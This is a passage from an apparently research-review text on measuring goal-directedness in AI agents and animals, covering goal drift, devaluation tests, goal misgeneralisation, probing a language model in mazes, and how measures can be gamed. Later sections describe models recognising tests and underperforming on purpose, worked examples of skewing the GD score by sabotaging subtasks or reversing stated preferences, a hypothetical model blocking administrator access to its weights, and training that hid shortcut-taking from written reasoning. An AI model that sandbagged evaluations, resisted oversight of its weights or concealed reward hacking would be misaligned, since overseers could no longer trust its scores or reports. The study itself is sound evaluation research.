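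The drift score is the share of the budget that the agent invests in line with its goal when nobody is pressuring it, minus the share when somebody is. If the agent puts 80% into suitable stocks without pressure and 60% under pressure, the score is 0.2. Arike and colleagues set negative differences to zero before averaging over 20 pairs of runs, so chance alone can produce a small positive score. An agent equally likely to be 0.1 above or below its usual share would average 0.05 without drifting.

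The models tested were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. When the prompt simply stated the goal, scores ranged from 0.25 to 0.37 for agents told to minimise emissions and from 0.51 to 0.93 for those told to maximise profit. Telling the agents that the stated goal was their only goal removed most of the drift.

That instruction was not enough in a harder version, where agents first had to pursue profit as a temporary step and then return to cutting emissions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong stocks in 240 runs, even after 64 rounds of trading for profit, but GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 rounds. Most agents were better at buying the right stocks than at selling the wrong ones they already held, so a score based only on purchases would have missed much of the drift.

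To find the cause, Arike and colleagues replaced the profit-seeking phase with filler text of the same length. Most of the drift disappeared, so distance from the original instruction was not the main cause. When they replaced the agent's own earlier messages with random strings, drift increased with the number of such messages. They suggest that agents tend to continue patterns in their own past behaviour, though most of the correlations supporting this were not statistically significant.

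The experiment with random strings also shows that a high score needn't mean the agent has adopted a new goal. An agent that copied the meaningless messages would stop trading and so get the highest possible score. Some agents may have kept the same broader goal. Emails that presented the change as a way to help pension funds caused more drift than blunt demands, as one would expect if the agents were trying to be helpful.

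At the end of each run in the hardest setting, the researchers asked the agent what its goal was. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never named a goal that conflicted with its instructions, while GPT-4o mini did in a large majority of runs, so the agents' statements broadly matched their trades. Arike and colleagues studied only goals given in a prompt, not goals acquired in training. They advise against using their simulation to compare later models, because it was already too easy for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

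## Whether behaviour adapts when its consequences change

An observer who watches a system only in its usual surroundings can't tell a goal from a habit, because both can produce the same behaviour there. In *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior*, Shah illustrates this with two programs that play tic-tac-toe. One takes the rules and the position as inputs and searches all possible continuations for the best move, assuming its opponent also plays well. The other looks up each position in a table and plays the listed move. If the table contains exactly the moves the search would find, the two programs play identical games, so any score based on those games is the same for both.

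If the winning rule is reversed, so that anyone who gets three in a row loses, the searching program still plays perfectly once it has the new rule. The table still contains moves that lead towards three in a row, so a player following it loses to almost anyone.

Description length might not distinguish the table from the search program either. *Minimal Size Tic Tac Toe Trees* (Lomont, 2024) presents a table of only 22 entries that never loses at tic-tac-toe, so the table could be as short as the search program. MEG has a related limitation, because it scores behaviour only in the situations a system meets.

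Shah treats the claim that a system has a goal as a prediction about what it will do in new circumstances. For example, people who worry that an AI system would stop them from turning it off are predicting its behaviour in a situation it may never have encountered. One reader argued that even the table is partly the product of a goal, since somebody must have chosen it from all the possible tables. Shah agreed, but replied that this goal needn't be inside the system.

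### The devaluation test

Psychologists test whether an animal's behaviour is goal-directed or habitual by making its reward worthless. A rat learns to press a lever for food. The experimenters then *devalue* the food, either by letting the rat eat its fill or by making it ill after it eats the food, and give it access to the lever again. The rat should now press less if it was pressing because it wanted the food, and as much as before if it was pressing out of habit.

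*Inhibition of vascular adhesion protein 1 protects dopamine neurons* describes a typical procedure. After training, rats had free access to a sugar solution for 30 minutes a day on three days. Half the rats then received an injection of lithium chloride each day, which causes nausea, and the other half received salt water. Over the next two days, each rat had two ten-minute sessions with the lever, but pressing it delivered nothing.

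An experiment in *Stimulus control of habits* shows why pressing the lever should produce nothing during the test. Rats learned which of two levers to press in response to each of two signals. Some then received lithium chloride, to make them averse to the sugar pellets, and others received salt water. The averse rats ate fewer pellets, but when pressing produced none, they pressed as much as the others, because they were pressing out of habit. They pressed less only when pressing produced pellets again. An experimenter who ran only the test with pellets could have mistaken this habit for goal-directed behaviour.

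A rat might also keep pressing because the devaluation didn't work. *Accelerated habit formation following amphetamine exposure* checks for this by counting visits to the food tray. Rats with an aversion to the food visited the tray less often than other rats but pressed the lever just as much, so the food had lost its value and only the pressing was habitual.

Other rats do adapt. In *A Closer Look at the Effects of Repeated Cocaine Exposure*, rats had learned to press two levers for two different rewards. After the experimenters let them have as much of one reward as they wanted, they pressed its lever less than the other, even though neither lever was delivering a reward at the time.

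The size of this difference gives a graded score. *Chronic alcohol drinking persistently suppresses thalamostriatal excitation of cholinergic neurons* uses the index

(*V* − *D*) / (*V* + *D*),

where *V* is the number of presses for the reward that is still valuable and *D* the number for the devalued one. A rat that presses 60 times for the valuable reward and 20 times for the other scores 0.5. A rat that presses each lever 40 times scores 0. The experimenters repeat the test with the other reward devalued, so a rat that simply likes the left-hand lever scores +1 on one day and −1 on the other, an average of 0.

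### Adaptation as a definition of agency

In *Discovering Agents*, Zachary Kenton and colleagues base a formal definition on a similar idea, that an agent is a system that would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world differently. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe isn't an agent, because it would stay the same if the pipe were wider. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit is an agent, because it would choose another price if it learned that its customers had become more price-sensitive.

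The main example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. The mouse chooses left or right, but the floor is icy, so the mouse moves in the chosen direction with probability *p* = 0.75 and otherwise slips the other way. The cheese is on the right with probability *q* = 0.9 and otherwise on the left. If the mouse chooses right, it gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7.

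A causal diagram of this situation has three ordinary variables: the mouse's choice, its position, and whether it gets the cheese. Kenton and colleagues add a *mechanism variable* for each, which specifies how the ordinary variable depends on its causes. The mechanism for the choice is the mouse's decision rule, the mechanism for its position is *p*, and the mechanism for getting the cheese is *q*. An experimenter changes *p* or *q*, gives the mouse many runs to learn about the change, and then checks whether its decision rule has changed.

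| *p* (moves as intended) | *q* (cheese on the right) | Chance of cheese if it chooses right | Chance of cheese if it chooses left | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.3 | right |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.7 | left |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.7 | left |
| 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.3 | right |

A mouse that wants cheese goes left when only one of the two probabilities changes, and right again when both change. A mouse that always goes right does equally well in the top row, but it also goes right in every other row.

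Similar experiments show what the mouse cares about. If the experimenter gives it cheese with a fixed probability wherever it stands, and it stops responding to changes in the ice, then it cared about its position only as a way of getting cheese. The experimenter can also make the mouse's choice irrelevant to where it ends up. An agent should then stop responding to changes in the cheese's location, because its choice no longer affects anything. If the mouse's rule still changed, it would be for some reason other than the effects of its choice.

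Kenton and colleagues prove that this procedure correctly identifies decisions and utilities, given some strong assumptions. Agents must respond optimally to every change, and the experimenter must be able to make any variable depend on its causes in any way. The procedure can fail when these assumptions don't hold. For example, it counts a person and a robot as one agent if they share the same utility. Measuring a decision rule exactly would also take infinitely many runs, so the method suits thought experiments and software simulations better than experiments on live mice.

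The observer also has to choose the variables and mark by hand which ones are mechanisms. The procedure then identifies which ordinary variables are decisions and which are utilities, but its answer depends on what the diagram includes. For example, if the observer leaves out the cheese, the procedure labels the mouse's position as a utility.

MacDermott and colleagues, whose own measure was inspired by this work, object that whether a causal model contains an agent depends on whether it represents the same facts with mechanism variables or ordinary ones. They also object that the answer can only be yes or no, although Dennett's view of agency allows for degrees. Even a slight change in the mouse's decision rule counts, whereas the devaluation index measures how large the change is.

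The result can also depend on where the observer draws the system's boundary. If somebody altered a heater to cool the room, an existing thermostat wouldn't adapt, so by this definition it isn't an agent. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the change, so the thermostat and its design process together are an agent. Similarly, Kenton and colleagues regard an AI system's training process as an agent, but generally not the policy it produces, because that policy no longer changes. A fixed program can still adapt if it receives the relevant information as an input, as the searching tic-tac-toe player does. A language model might also adapt to a change described in its prompt.

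Whether a test classifies behaviour as goal-directed also depends on how much time it allows for learning. Rats with a habit kept pressing for devalued food until pressing delivered it again, and then they pressed less. The devaluation test classifies this as habit. The procedure in *Discovering Agents* gives the animal time to learn before measuring its decision rule, so it would probably classify the same rats as agents.

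One of the paper's examples applies the definition to a safety problem, in which a content recommender might push its users towards extreme views because their clicks would then be easier to predict. Tom Everitt, one of the paper's authors, and other colleagues had earlier proposed preventing this by rewarding the recommender for the clicks predicted by a model of each user's original opinions, so that it would gain nothing by changing those opinions. But if developers build the model from records of past clicks, the model also reflects how people react to recommendations. If people reacted differently, the predicted clicks would differ, and the recommender would learn a different policy. By the adaptation test, the recommender would still be influencing its users in a goal-directed way.

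### Two goals that fit equally well

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) gave the standard demonstration in AI in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained an agent to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward by reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right end. When they put it somewhere else, the agent usually ignored it and ran on to the end of the level. They call this *goal misgeneralisation*, which means that an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but pursues a goal other than the one its training rewarded.

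An agent that wants the coin and an agent that wants to reach the right-hand end would make the same moves in every training level, so watching even a million of those levels wouldn't change the odds between the two goals. Suppose an observer expects the first agent to run past the coin in 5% of new levels where the coin is not at the end, and the second to do so in 95%. If the agent runs past the coin in one new level, the odds of "reach the end" against "get the coin" rise by a factor of 19, and if it does so in two, they rise by a factor of 361.

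The success rate alone can be misleading even after the change. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained in the same way got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, but a baseline agent got it in 55.50% because the coin often lies on the way. The trained agent's small advantage could come from its skill at avoiding monsters and lava rather than from wanting the coin.

More varied training reduced the problem. Langosco and colleagues found that putting the coin in a random place in 2% of the training levels made the agent much more likely to pursue the coin. A replication in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) spread the coins over the last 20% of each training level, and the resulting agent could find coins anywhere.

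An agent can also confuse things other than location with its goal. Langosco and colleagues trained another agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then made it choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time. A third agent earned rewards by opening chests, each of which required a key. Chests were twice as common as keys in training. When the researchers made keys twice as common as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although it could use only half of them.

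They also applied Orseau and colleagues' comparison of agents with devices to simulated paths in a small grid, where any open square could be the goal. The scores are in nats, and lower is better.

| Behaviour after the change | Cost as an agent | Cost as a device | Probability of being an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goes to the goal, wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |
| Goes to where the goal used to be | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
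| Gets stuck when it starts somewhere new | 72 | 69 | 0.07 |

The comparison correctly separates an agent with the wrong goal from one that no longer pursues any goal. But a system with the wrong goal gets the same high probability as one with the right goal, so an observer must also identify which goal best explains the behaviour.

### A language model in a changing maze

Arghal and colleagues tested GPT-OSS-20B in mazes it could see in full, ranging from 7 × 7 to 15 × 15 squares and from completely open to densely walled. They made ten mazes for each combination of size and density and ran the model ten times in each. The share of its moves that were optimal fell from 97% in the smallest mazes to 79% in the largest, and from 100% in open mazes to 67% in the densest. The decline fits a model that pursues the goal with limited skill, but by itself it can't rule out a model that tries less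 hard when the task is harder.

They then changed the mazes without changing their difficulty, by reflecting them, rotating them 90 degrees, flipping them along a diagonal, or swapping the start and the goal. Across 300 pairs of mazes, none of these changes had a statistically significant effect on the model's success or accuracy, so the model doesn't seem to rely on a preference for certain directions. But this is a mild test, because the original mazes were random and rotating a random maze produces one much like the others.

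Removing the locked door made the key useless, like a devalued food, so this test was more revealing. A model directed only at reaching the goal square should then have ignored the key, but GPT-OSS-20B still picked it up on 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves were towards it. Its success rate also fell slightly, from 100% to 98.9%, although the task had become easier. In the mazes with two equally short routes, it reached the goal on 71.4% of runs when one route contained a useless key, and on 75.5% when neither did.

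Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games, and that this association competed with the goal in the prompt. The prompt may also have contributed, since it included a long explanation of how keys and doors work even when the maze had no door.

### What internal evidence adds

The same researchers also recorded the model's *activations*, the numbers a neural network computes as it processes text, and trained small networks called *probes* to read information from them. One probe used activations from just before the model started reasoning to predict what was in each square of the maze. It was right for about 70% of squares, and its best guesses for the positions of the model and the goal were less than two squares off on average. It was worse at locating walls.

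This gave the researchers an approximate map of the maze as the model represented it. They could then check whether moves that were mistakes in the real maze would have been sensible on the decoded map.

| Maze size | Moves that were optimal in the real maze | Moves that were optimal on the decoded map | Real mistakes that were optimal on the decoded map |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 × 7 | 97.3% | 90.1% | 48.3% |
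| 9 × 9 | 95.2% | 88.2% | 42.4% |
| 11 × 11 | 84.1% | 77.3% | 74.2% |
| 13 × 13 | 79.4% | 78.5% | 64.5% |
| 15 × 15 | 78.7% | 78.5% | 60.1% |

On average, 58% of the model's mistakes would have been optimal moves if the decoded map had been accurate. Arghal and colleagues conclude that many of its failures came from an imprecise internal map of the maze rather than a lack of goal-directedness. If so, probes could help distinguish effort from ability without a separate test of each skill.

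The 58% figure is weaker evidence for this than it appears. Often two of the four moves lead towards a goal, so a move that is wrong in the real maze has a fair chance of being right on any inaccurate map, even one the model doesn't use. The real maze also explained the model's moves at least as well as the decoded map did at every size. The researchers attribute this to reducing a blurred map to one position each for the model and the goal. When they allowed several candidate positions, the map explained more moves than the real maze did, but some improvement was inevitable because extra candidates make more moves count as optimal.

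Other probes tested for plans. A probe could predict the model's next move 41.5% of the time before the model reasoned and 66.5% of the time afterwards, compared with 25% for guessing. The accuracy of the decoded map fell from 75% to 60% after reasoning. Reasoning seems to replace information about the whole maze with information about what to do next. Before reasoning, a probe could also predict all of the first five moves correctly 7.3% of the time. Random guessing would achieve 0.1%, but this is a weak baseline because paths through a maze often continue in the same direction.

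A probe can find information that the model doesn't use. To test for this, Arghal and colleagues replaced some of the model's activations with those from a maze in which they had moved either the model's position or the goal. Replacing activations in one layer never changed the chosen move in 456 attempts. Replacing them in all layers did change it, but when the replacement covers the whole description of the maze, this is almost the same as giving the model a different maze. The experiments therefore don't show that the model relied on the activations that the probes read. *Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence* also proposes interventions to distinguish systems that only appear to have goals from systems with mechanisms that store them.

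Internal evidence may become more important as models write down less of their reasoning. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside neural networks, has shifted from trying to explain models completely to work that could improve safety within about 18 months. This includes investigating what a model was "thinking" when it attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up a forbidden action.

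A model may recognise a behavioural experiment and change its behaviour because it is being tested. One of the interpretability team's tools can help detect this. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that trains one language model to describe activations in words and another to reconstruct the activations from the description. In a pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases in which the model believed it was in a test but didn't say so. The training rewards accurate reconstruction and doesn't directly reward truthful descriptions, so the researchers checked their findings with other methods. The team doesn't yet consider such tools reliable enough to be the main line of defence.

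Behavioural experiments test only the changes that someone thinks of making, and there are formal limits on how far anyone can extrapolate from the results. If ten features of an environment always occur together in training, the agent has encountered only one or two of the 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible combinations of present and absent features.

Internal evidence can suggest which changes to try, as it did in CoinRun. The agent had an *actor*, which chose the moves, and a *critic*, which estimated future reward. Langosco and colleagues found that the critic's estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere and peaked next to the final wall, and that a visible coin made no clear difference to them. The peak suggested that the agent's goal was to reach the wall. But when the researchers let the agent pass through the wall, it kept going right all 114 times it got there, so the critic's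 estimates had suggested the wrong goal.

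## Which measures are robust and which can be gamed

The measures can give completely different results for the same system. The table shows their results for a thermostat, a lookup table that plays a game perfectly, a mouse that always turns left (the rule "always do A"), a mouse that minimises the utility by always walking away from the cheese, and a competent mouse that chooses at random on 20% of its moves. In the corridor, half of those random moves are right by chance, so the competent mouse finds the cheese 90% of the time.

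Percentages are shares of the highest possible score, and odds are for ten runs. An asterisk marks a verdict that depends on a choice the observer makes.

| Measure | What it needs | Rival or baseline | Computable? | Thermostat | Perfect lookup table | Always left | Minimiser | 20% random moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEG, known utility | Behaviour, a utility function, a way to run other policies | Uniform guess | In small environments | 100%* | Up to 100% | 0%* | 100%* | 53%* |
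| Best fit over many utilities (IRL, or MEG with an unknown utility) | The same, with a class of utilities | Uniform guess | Approximately, in small environments | 100%* | Up to 100%* | 0% or 100%* | 100% | 53%* |
| Agents and devices | Behaviour, a list of goals, a list of rules | The rules | With short lists | Between even and 3.3 to 1 for agent* | Agent, in a large game* | Between 77 to 1 for device and 1.6 to 1 for agent* | 3.3 to 1 for agent* | 1.6 to 1 for agent* |
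| Kosoy's measures | The whole policy | The simplest policy that does as well | No | Near 0 | Near 0, or high if computation counts* | Near 0 | Near 0 | Near 0 |
| GD | A task, and separate tests of each ability | Random actions, and full use of ability | For tasks that divide into parts | 1* | 1 | 0* | −1* | 0.8 or 1* |
| Consistency of choices | Answers about many pairs of outcomes | Coin toss | Yes | No answers to score | No answers to score | Indifferent* | Consistent | Fairly consistent |
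| Adaptation | Behaviour before and after a change in consequences | Unchanged behaviour | If the observer can make the change | No* | No* | No | Yes | Yes |

The thermostat is much like the mouse in the corridor. Suppose the room is too cold half the time and too warm the other half, and the thermostat always switches the heating correctly. It gets the full 0.69 nats of MEG per decision for a utility that rewards moving towards the set temperature, but zero for one that rewards saving fuel, because it heats exactly as often as a random switch would.

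The comparison of agents with devices depends on which device rules are on the list. If the device has to learn separately what to do in a cold room and in a warm one, the odds after ten readings are 3.3 to 1 that the thermostat is an agent, the same as for the mouse that always finds the cheese. If the only device on the list is "heat when it is cold, otherwise don't", with a single unknown error rate, it makes the same predictions as the goal and the odds are even. The thermostat fails the adaptation test unless the observer counts its designers as part of the system.

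MEG gives the lookup table the same score as a search program that plays the same moves. That score is the maximum if every position has a single best move, and lower if some positions have several. If Kosoy's measure puts no limits on computation, it gives the table a score near zero, however big the table is, because a short search program could produce the same moves. If the measure counts time and memory, the table could score highly, because the perfect player of a large game that uses the least time and memory may be very complex. The table fails the adaptation test when the rules of the game are reversed, unless it also has entries for the reversed game. With enough entries, a table can pass any fixed list of tests.

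The always-left mouse has a MEG of zero if the target is the cheese and the maximum MEG if the target is where the mouse ends up. If its sense of smell is perfect, its GD is 0 for finding cheese and 1 for reaching the left end. A language model that always answers "A" looks indifferent if the experimenter swaps the order of the options. If the experimenter instead always lists a horse before a kayak or a storage account, and a kayak before a storage account, the same model appears to have a perfectly consistent ranking.

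The minimiser gets the maximum MEG, or the negative of that maximum if the observer adds a sign. The comparison with devices classes it as an agent only because the error rate can be as high as 1. If the observer caps the error rate at one half, the odds become about 310 to 1 in favour of a device. Kosoy's measures give every mouse in the corridor, including the minimiser, a score near zero because every policy there is simple.

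The mouse with 20% random moves has a MEG of 0.37 nats out of 0.69 in the corridor, but the effect of random moves depends heavily on the task. In MacDermott and colleagues' CliffWorld, an agent with 20% random moves scored 1.5 for the known utility, only 4% of the optimal policy's 37.8. With an unknown utility, it scored 17.4, about half of the optimal policy's 34.3. The mouse's GD is 0.8 if the test of its nose brings out its full ability, but 1 if it makes the same random moves during that test. In a devaluation test with two levers, 90% of its presses would be on the lever whose reward is still valued, giving an index of 0.8.

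Xu and Rivera's ratio does not give any of these systems a fixed score, because the score depends on how many random rewards would favour the same moves. At the fork in the earlier example, "always left" scored half as much as going right.

### Whether there is a fact to measure

So many of the results depend on the observer that there may be no objective fact to measure. Rajcic and Søgaard argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively.

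One of Rajcic and Søgaard's reasons is that goals can be more or less specific. A tennis player may want to win a match, or to win it by a certain margin or within a certain time. A mouse may want this particular piece of cheese or any cheese, and may want to eat it now or claim it for later. Each extra condition defines another goal. They think it is very hard in general to tell whether a system is pursuing a goal or a slightly more specific version of it.

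This seems to be mainly a problem for identifying the goal. If all the cheese in the corridor is cheddar, "wants cheddar" and "wants cheese" predict the same moves, so they give the same score. The observer can add some brie to find out which is right. A more specific goal changes the score only when the system acts on the finer distinction, as the mouse did when it always chose cheddar over brie.

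Goals can also be vague. Rajcic and Søgaard ask whether a mouse that wants to obtain cheese would be satisfied with the legal rights to it, and whether wanting cheese with olives, but not cheese alone, counts as wanting cheese. They compare the mouse to a language model that might be trying to block administrator access to its own weights.

Vagueness like this can change a score a lot. Suppose that in ten runs the model refuses access four times, delays it by asking for confirmation four times, and grants it twice. If an observer classifies each run as either blocking or not blocking, and counts delays as blocking, the model blocks access 80% of the time and has a MEG of 0.19. If delays don't count, it blocks access only 40% of the time and has a MEG of 0.02. The two definitions even lead to opposite conclusions about whether the model tends to block access. The ten runs don't determine which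 definition to use, but the observer can choose one beforehand based on which behaviour would do harm.

Rajcic and Søgaard's remaining objection concerns systems that respond to each other. For example, two mice are in a grid with one piece of cheese, and each decides where to go partly by watching the other. If one mouse sees the other walk away from the cheese, it has to work out whether the other is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell. MEG's causal diagrams can't contain loops, so they can't represent two decisions that each depend on the other. Game theory has methods for such cases, but Rajcic and Søgaard point out that the computation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions.

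An observer can avoid the loop by fixing the policy of a mouse's companion and treating the companion as part of the environment. The mouse's score then depends on what the companion does. Suppose the mouse always goes right, and the utility function rewards it for ending up at a different end from its companion. If the companion always goes left, the mouse has a MEG of 0.69. If the companion tosses a coin, every policy succeeds half the time, so the same mouse has a MEG of zero. The score is a sensible measure of the mouse with a given companion, but it doesn't describe the mouse on its own.

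They argue that looking inside the system doesn't remove the difficulty, because different mechanisms can produce the same goal-directed behaviour. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, then trained classifiers to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifiers did no better than chance, although running a network would have revealed the task. The researchers take the classifiers' failure as evidence that networks don't encode goals directly. But they tried only two kinds of classifier, both working from raw weights, so the failure is weak evidence that no difference exists.

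Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a goal-directedness score describes the relation between a system and the framework used to model it. They want researchers to state their assumptions prominently and use the measures only in suitable settings, though they don't consider the measures misguided. They would rather put agents in realistic simulations and watch for features such as persistence and sensitivity to norms. This seems to bring back the problem they want to avoid, because an observer has to decide what a system is persisting at before measuring how long it persists.

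### Agency relative to a frame

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, reach a similar conclusion about agency in general. They start from a standard account in which an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its behaviour to pursue that goal. They argue that an observer must make a prior commitment to check each of these four conditions, and they call the four commitments together a *reference frame*.

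- **Boundary.** The physicist Niels Bohr gave the example of a person holding a stick, which may count as part of the person or part of the surroundings. With a learning program, the observer can draw the boundary around the whole neural network and its random number generator, or only around the last few layers.
- **Source of action.** Whether a causal model contains an agent depends on which variables it includes, as Kenton and colleagues acknowledge in *Discovering Agents*.
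- **Goal.** A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees could have the goal of setting the room to 20 degrees. A rock could have the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock. The observer needs some principle for dismissing these goals.
- **Adaptation.** A policy that responds differently to different inputs adapts in one sense. In another it is fixed, because it always responds to the same input in the same way.

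One of the results in the table depends on where we draw the boundary between the mouse and its environment, even though the mouse's movements are identical either way. If the source of the 20% random moves is part of the mouse, the mouse walks towards the cheese 90% of the time and has a MEG of 0.37. If the source is part of the environment, like the ice in *Discovering Agents*, the mouse always chooses the right direction but sometimes moves the wrong way, and its MEG is 0.69.

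Abel and colleagues present a philosophical argument and leave a formal definition of frames, and a proof, to future work. Their weakest claim is that the choice of frame is arbitrary, since a verdict can depend on the frame without all frames being equally good. They mention that Dennett's intentional stance could offer a way to choose between frames by how well each predicts or explains, but they consider the choice of principle an open question.

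Dennett's *Real Patterns* offers a reply to both papers. On his account, a pattern is real if it shortens the description of the data, whether or not anyone has noticed it. Suppose his frame of 900 black or white dots shows regular stripes, except that a random tenth of the dots have the wrong colour. Recording the errors takes about 420 bits, and describing the stripes takes a few more, so the pattern saves about half of the 900 bits. An observer has to look for stripes to find them, but looking doesn't create the saving, because the same observer would save nothing in a frame of random dots.

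Goals can be real in the same way. Once the observer has fixed the variables, the class of goals and the rival explanation, the behaviour determines how much better, in nats, the goal predicts it than the rival does. If a mouse chooses its moves by tossing a coin, the hypothesis that it wants cheese won't help predict its next hundred moves. *The Veto Variable* (2026) argues that a formal measure answers the worry about interpretation by making the interpretation explicit. It adds that a good fit to some goal doesn't establish that the system has that goal.

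Dennett's reply undermines the inference that if a score is relative to a frame, it isn't a fact about the system. Speed is also relative to a frame, yet two people who agree on the frame will measure the same speed. A system can still have more than one score, since different patterns can work in the same data, as they did for Dennett's two gamblers. The dispute matters in practice when reasonable frames give very different scores and the observer has no independent reason to prefer one. An honest observer would then report a range of scores and state the frame for each.

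### Flattering variables and tasks

An evaluator who is free to choose the frame can pick one that gives the result they want. They can make a system look strongly goal-directed by including its own actions among the targets, or harmless by choosing a target it doesn't affect. In the comparison with devices, they can leave out an inconvenient rule or goal.

An evaluator can also do this by accident, by trying many targets and reporting the best. Suppose a mouse chooses its move by tossing a coin on each of ten runs. Its moves have an 11% chance of agreeing with any one irrelevant two-way target at least eight times or at most twice, which gives a MEG of 0.19 or more. If the evaluator tries 20 independent targets, the chance that at least one reaches that MEG is about 90%. Testing the winning target on new runs would expose the mistake.

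An evaluator could also report only total scores, which grow with the amount of behaviour. An unreliable mouse that makes choices in many corridors can therefore outscore a perfect mouse that makes only one.

The main way to game GD is to choose which tasks to use and how to divide them up. In *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, Everitt and colleagues note that several models were fully goal-directed on the cognitive-effort task but not on others. A company that reported only that task could truthfully say that its model had a GD of 1. They also note that a task may be divided into subtasks in several ways, and a model that seems fully goal-directed under one division may fall short under another. They would like GD to be measured on hundreds of tasks in dozens of domains, which would make selective reporting harder.

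Publishing the target variables, the rival explanations and the tasks before collecting data would prevent most of this. It wouldn't help if the evaluator failed to think of the right target. Comparisons are also fairer if the tasks are equally hard, which is why Arghal and colleagues rotated and reflected their mazes instead of drawing new ones.

### Noise that hides a goal

A mouse that heads for the cheese on one run in five and tosses a coin on the rest will find it 60% of the time. Its MEG is then

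ln 2 + 0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.4 ln 0.4 = 0.02 nats,

which is only 3% of the maximum of 0.69. Near chance, MEG grows with the square of the system's advantage. If the mouse succeeds with probability ½ + *d*, its MEG is roughly 2*d*², so halving the advantage cuts the score to a quarter.

| Share of runs on which the mouse pursues the cheese | Success rate | MEG as a share of the maximum | GD |
|---|---|---|---|
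| 100% | 100% | 100% | 1 |
| 80% | 90% | 53% | 0.8 |
| 60% | 80% | 28% | 0.6 |
| 20% | 60% | 3% | 0.2 |
| 0% | 50% | 0% | 0 |

GD falls in proportion to the share of runs on which the mouse pursues its goal, provided the observer knows that its nose is perfect. This makes GD easier to interpret than MEG when a system acts on a goal only part of the time. MEG gives the 60% mouse a score of only 3%, which is correct in the sense that a single run provides very little evidence of a goal. However, a reader could wrongly conclude from that score that the mouse hardly wants the cheese at all, when it wants the cheese on one run in five.

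More data makes a weak goal easier to detect. At 0.02 nats a run, the evidence against coin-tossing reaches odds of about 20 to 1 after 150 runs, on average. The adaptation test also needs a long record. In a devaluation test with two levers, a rat that presses the valuable one 60% of the time has an index of 0.2. With 100 presses, the typical error in that index is about 0.1.

The more worrying case is a system that acts on its goal only when the choice matters. Suppose it makes 999 trivial choices by tossing a coin and one crucial choice with complete reliability. Its MEG for the utility that depends on the crucial choice is 0.69. That is 0.1% of the general upper limit for 1,000 two-way choices, but 100% of the highest score any policy could achieve for that utility. The second maximum is the better one to divide by, because the first lets trivial decisions dilute the important one and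 makes the system look aimless.

In CliffWorld, noise reduced the known-utility score almost to zero, but searching over utility functions recovered much of it. An observer who finds a low score for a suspected goal should therefore test versions of that goal with milder penalties before concluding that the system doesn't pursue it.

### Behaving differently in a test

The system itself could also behave differently to change its score if it can tell when someone is testing it. GD is especially vulnerable to this because it depends on two separate tests.

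The earlier tower-builder averaged 16 cm, when random choices would give 13 cm and its full ability 18 cm, so its GD was 0.6. If it measures blocks a little worse in the subtasks and the observer therefore estimates its ability at 17 cm, its GD rises to (16 − 13)/(17 − 13) = 0.75. If it lowers the estimate to 16 cm, its GD is 1, and the observer concludes that it is doing its best.

A GD above 1 reveals a model that goes too far, but GD may not reveal a model that fails at everything. Suppose a model sabotages both the subtasks and the full task so thoroughly that its estimated and actual tower heights are both 12 cm, below the random baseline of 13 cm. Its GD is (12 − 13)/(12 − 13) = 1. The observer would notice the problem only by looking at the heights.

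A model could also lower its GD by doing worse on the full task. With towers of 14 cm and the original ability estimate, its GD would be 0.2. A model could do this to appear unambitious, or fail the subtasks to appear diligent, so both low and high GD scores can be manipulated.

Other measures have simpler weaknesses. A system can lower its MEG by acting at random with respect to the target during the test. It can fail an adaptation test by not changing its behaviour when the consequences of its actions change. A language model can answer questions about its preferences according to any ranking. If it reverses its real ranking of 500 outcomes, its answers will be as consistent as honest ones, but the fitted utilities will rank the outcomes in the opposite order to its real preferences.

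Kosoy's measures apply to a system's entire policy, including what it does when nobody is testing it, so a system can't keep its other behaviour out of the score by acting differently in tests. But an observer would have to estimate the score from the behaviour they had seen.

Every behavioural measure assumes that a model's behaviour in a test is a fair sample of its behaviour elsewhere. A model that recognises a test won't necessarily cheat on it, but an observer can no longer make that assumption. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has a section on whether the model recognises evaluations and underperforms on purpose. The forum post *a toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward* reports that a model mentioned being in an alignment test more often as capabilities training went on.

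### Training against a signal

Training can also distort a score even when nobody, including the model, is trying to deceive. If developers penalise a sign of bad behaviour, training may remove the sign but not the behaviour.

Google found this with written reasoning in a small training run, not part of any production model, where training acted directly on what the model wrote while reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the description of the run from Google's safety report. The table shows what happened to shortcuts, meaning ways of getting a high score without doing the task properly.

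| Change over the course of training | Result |
|---|---|
| Terms related to shortcuts in the written reasoning | down 61% |
| Features of solutions associated with shortcuts | up 26% |
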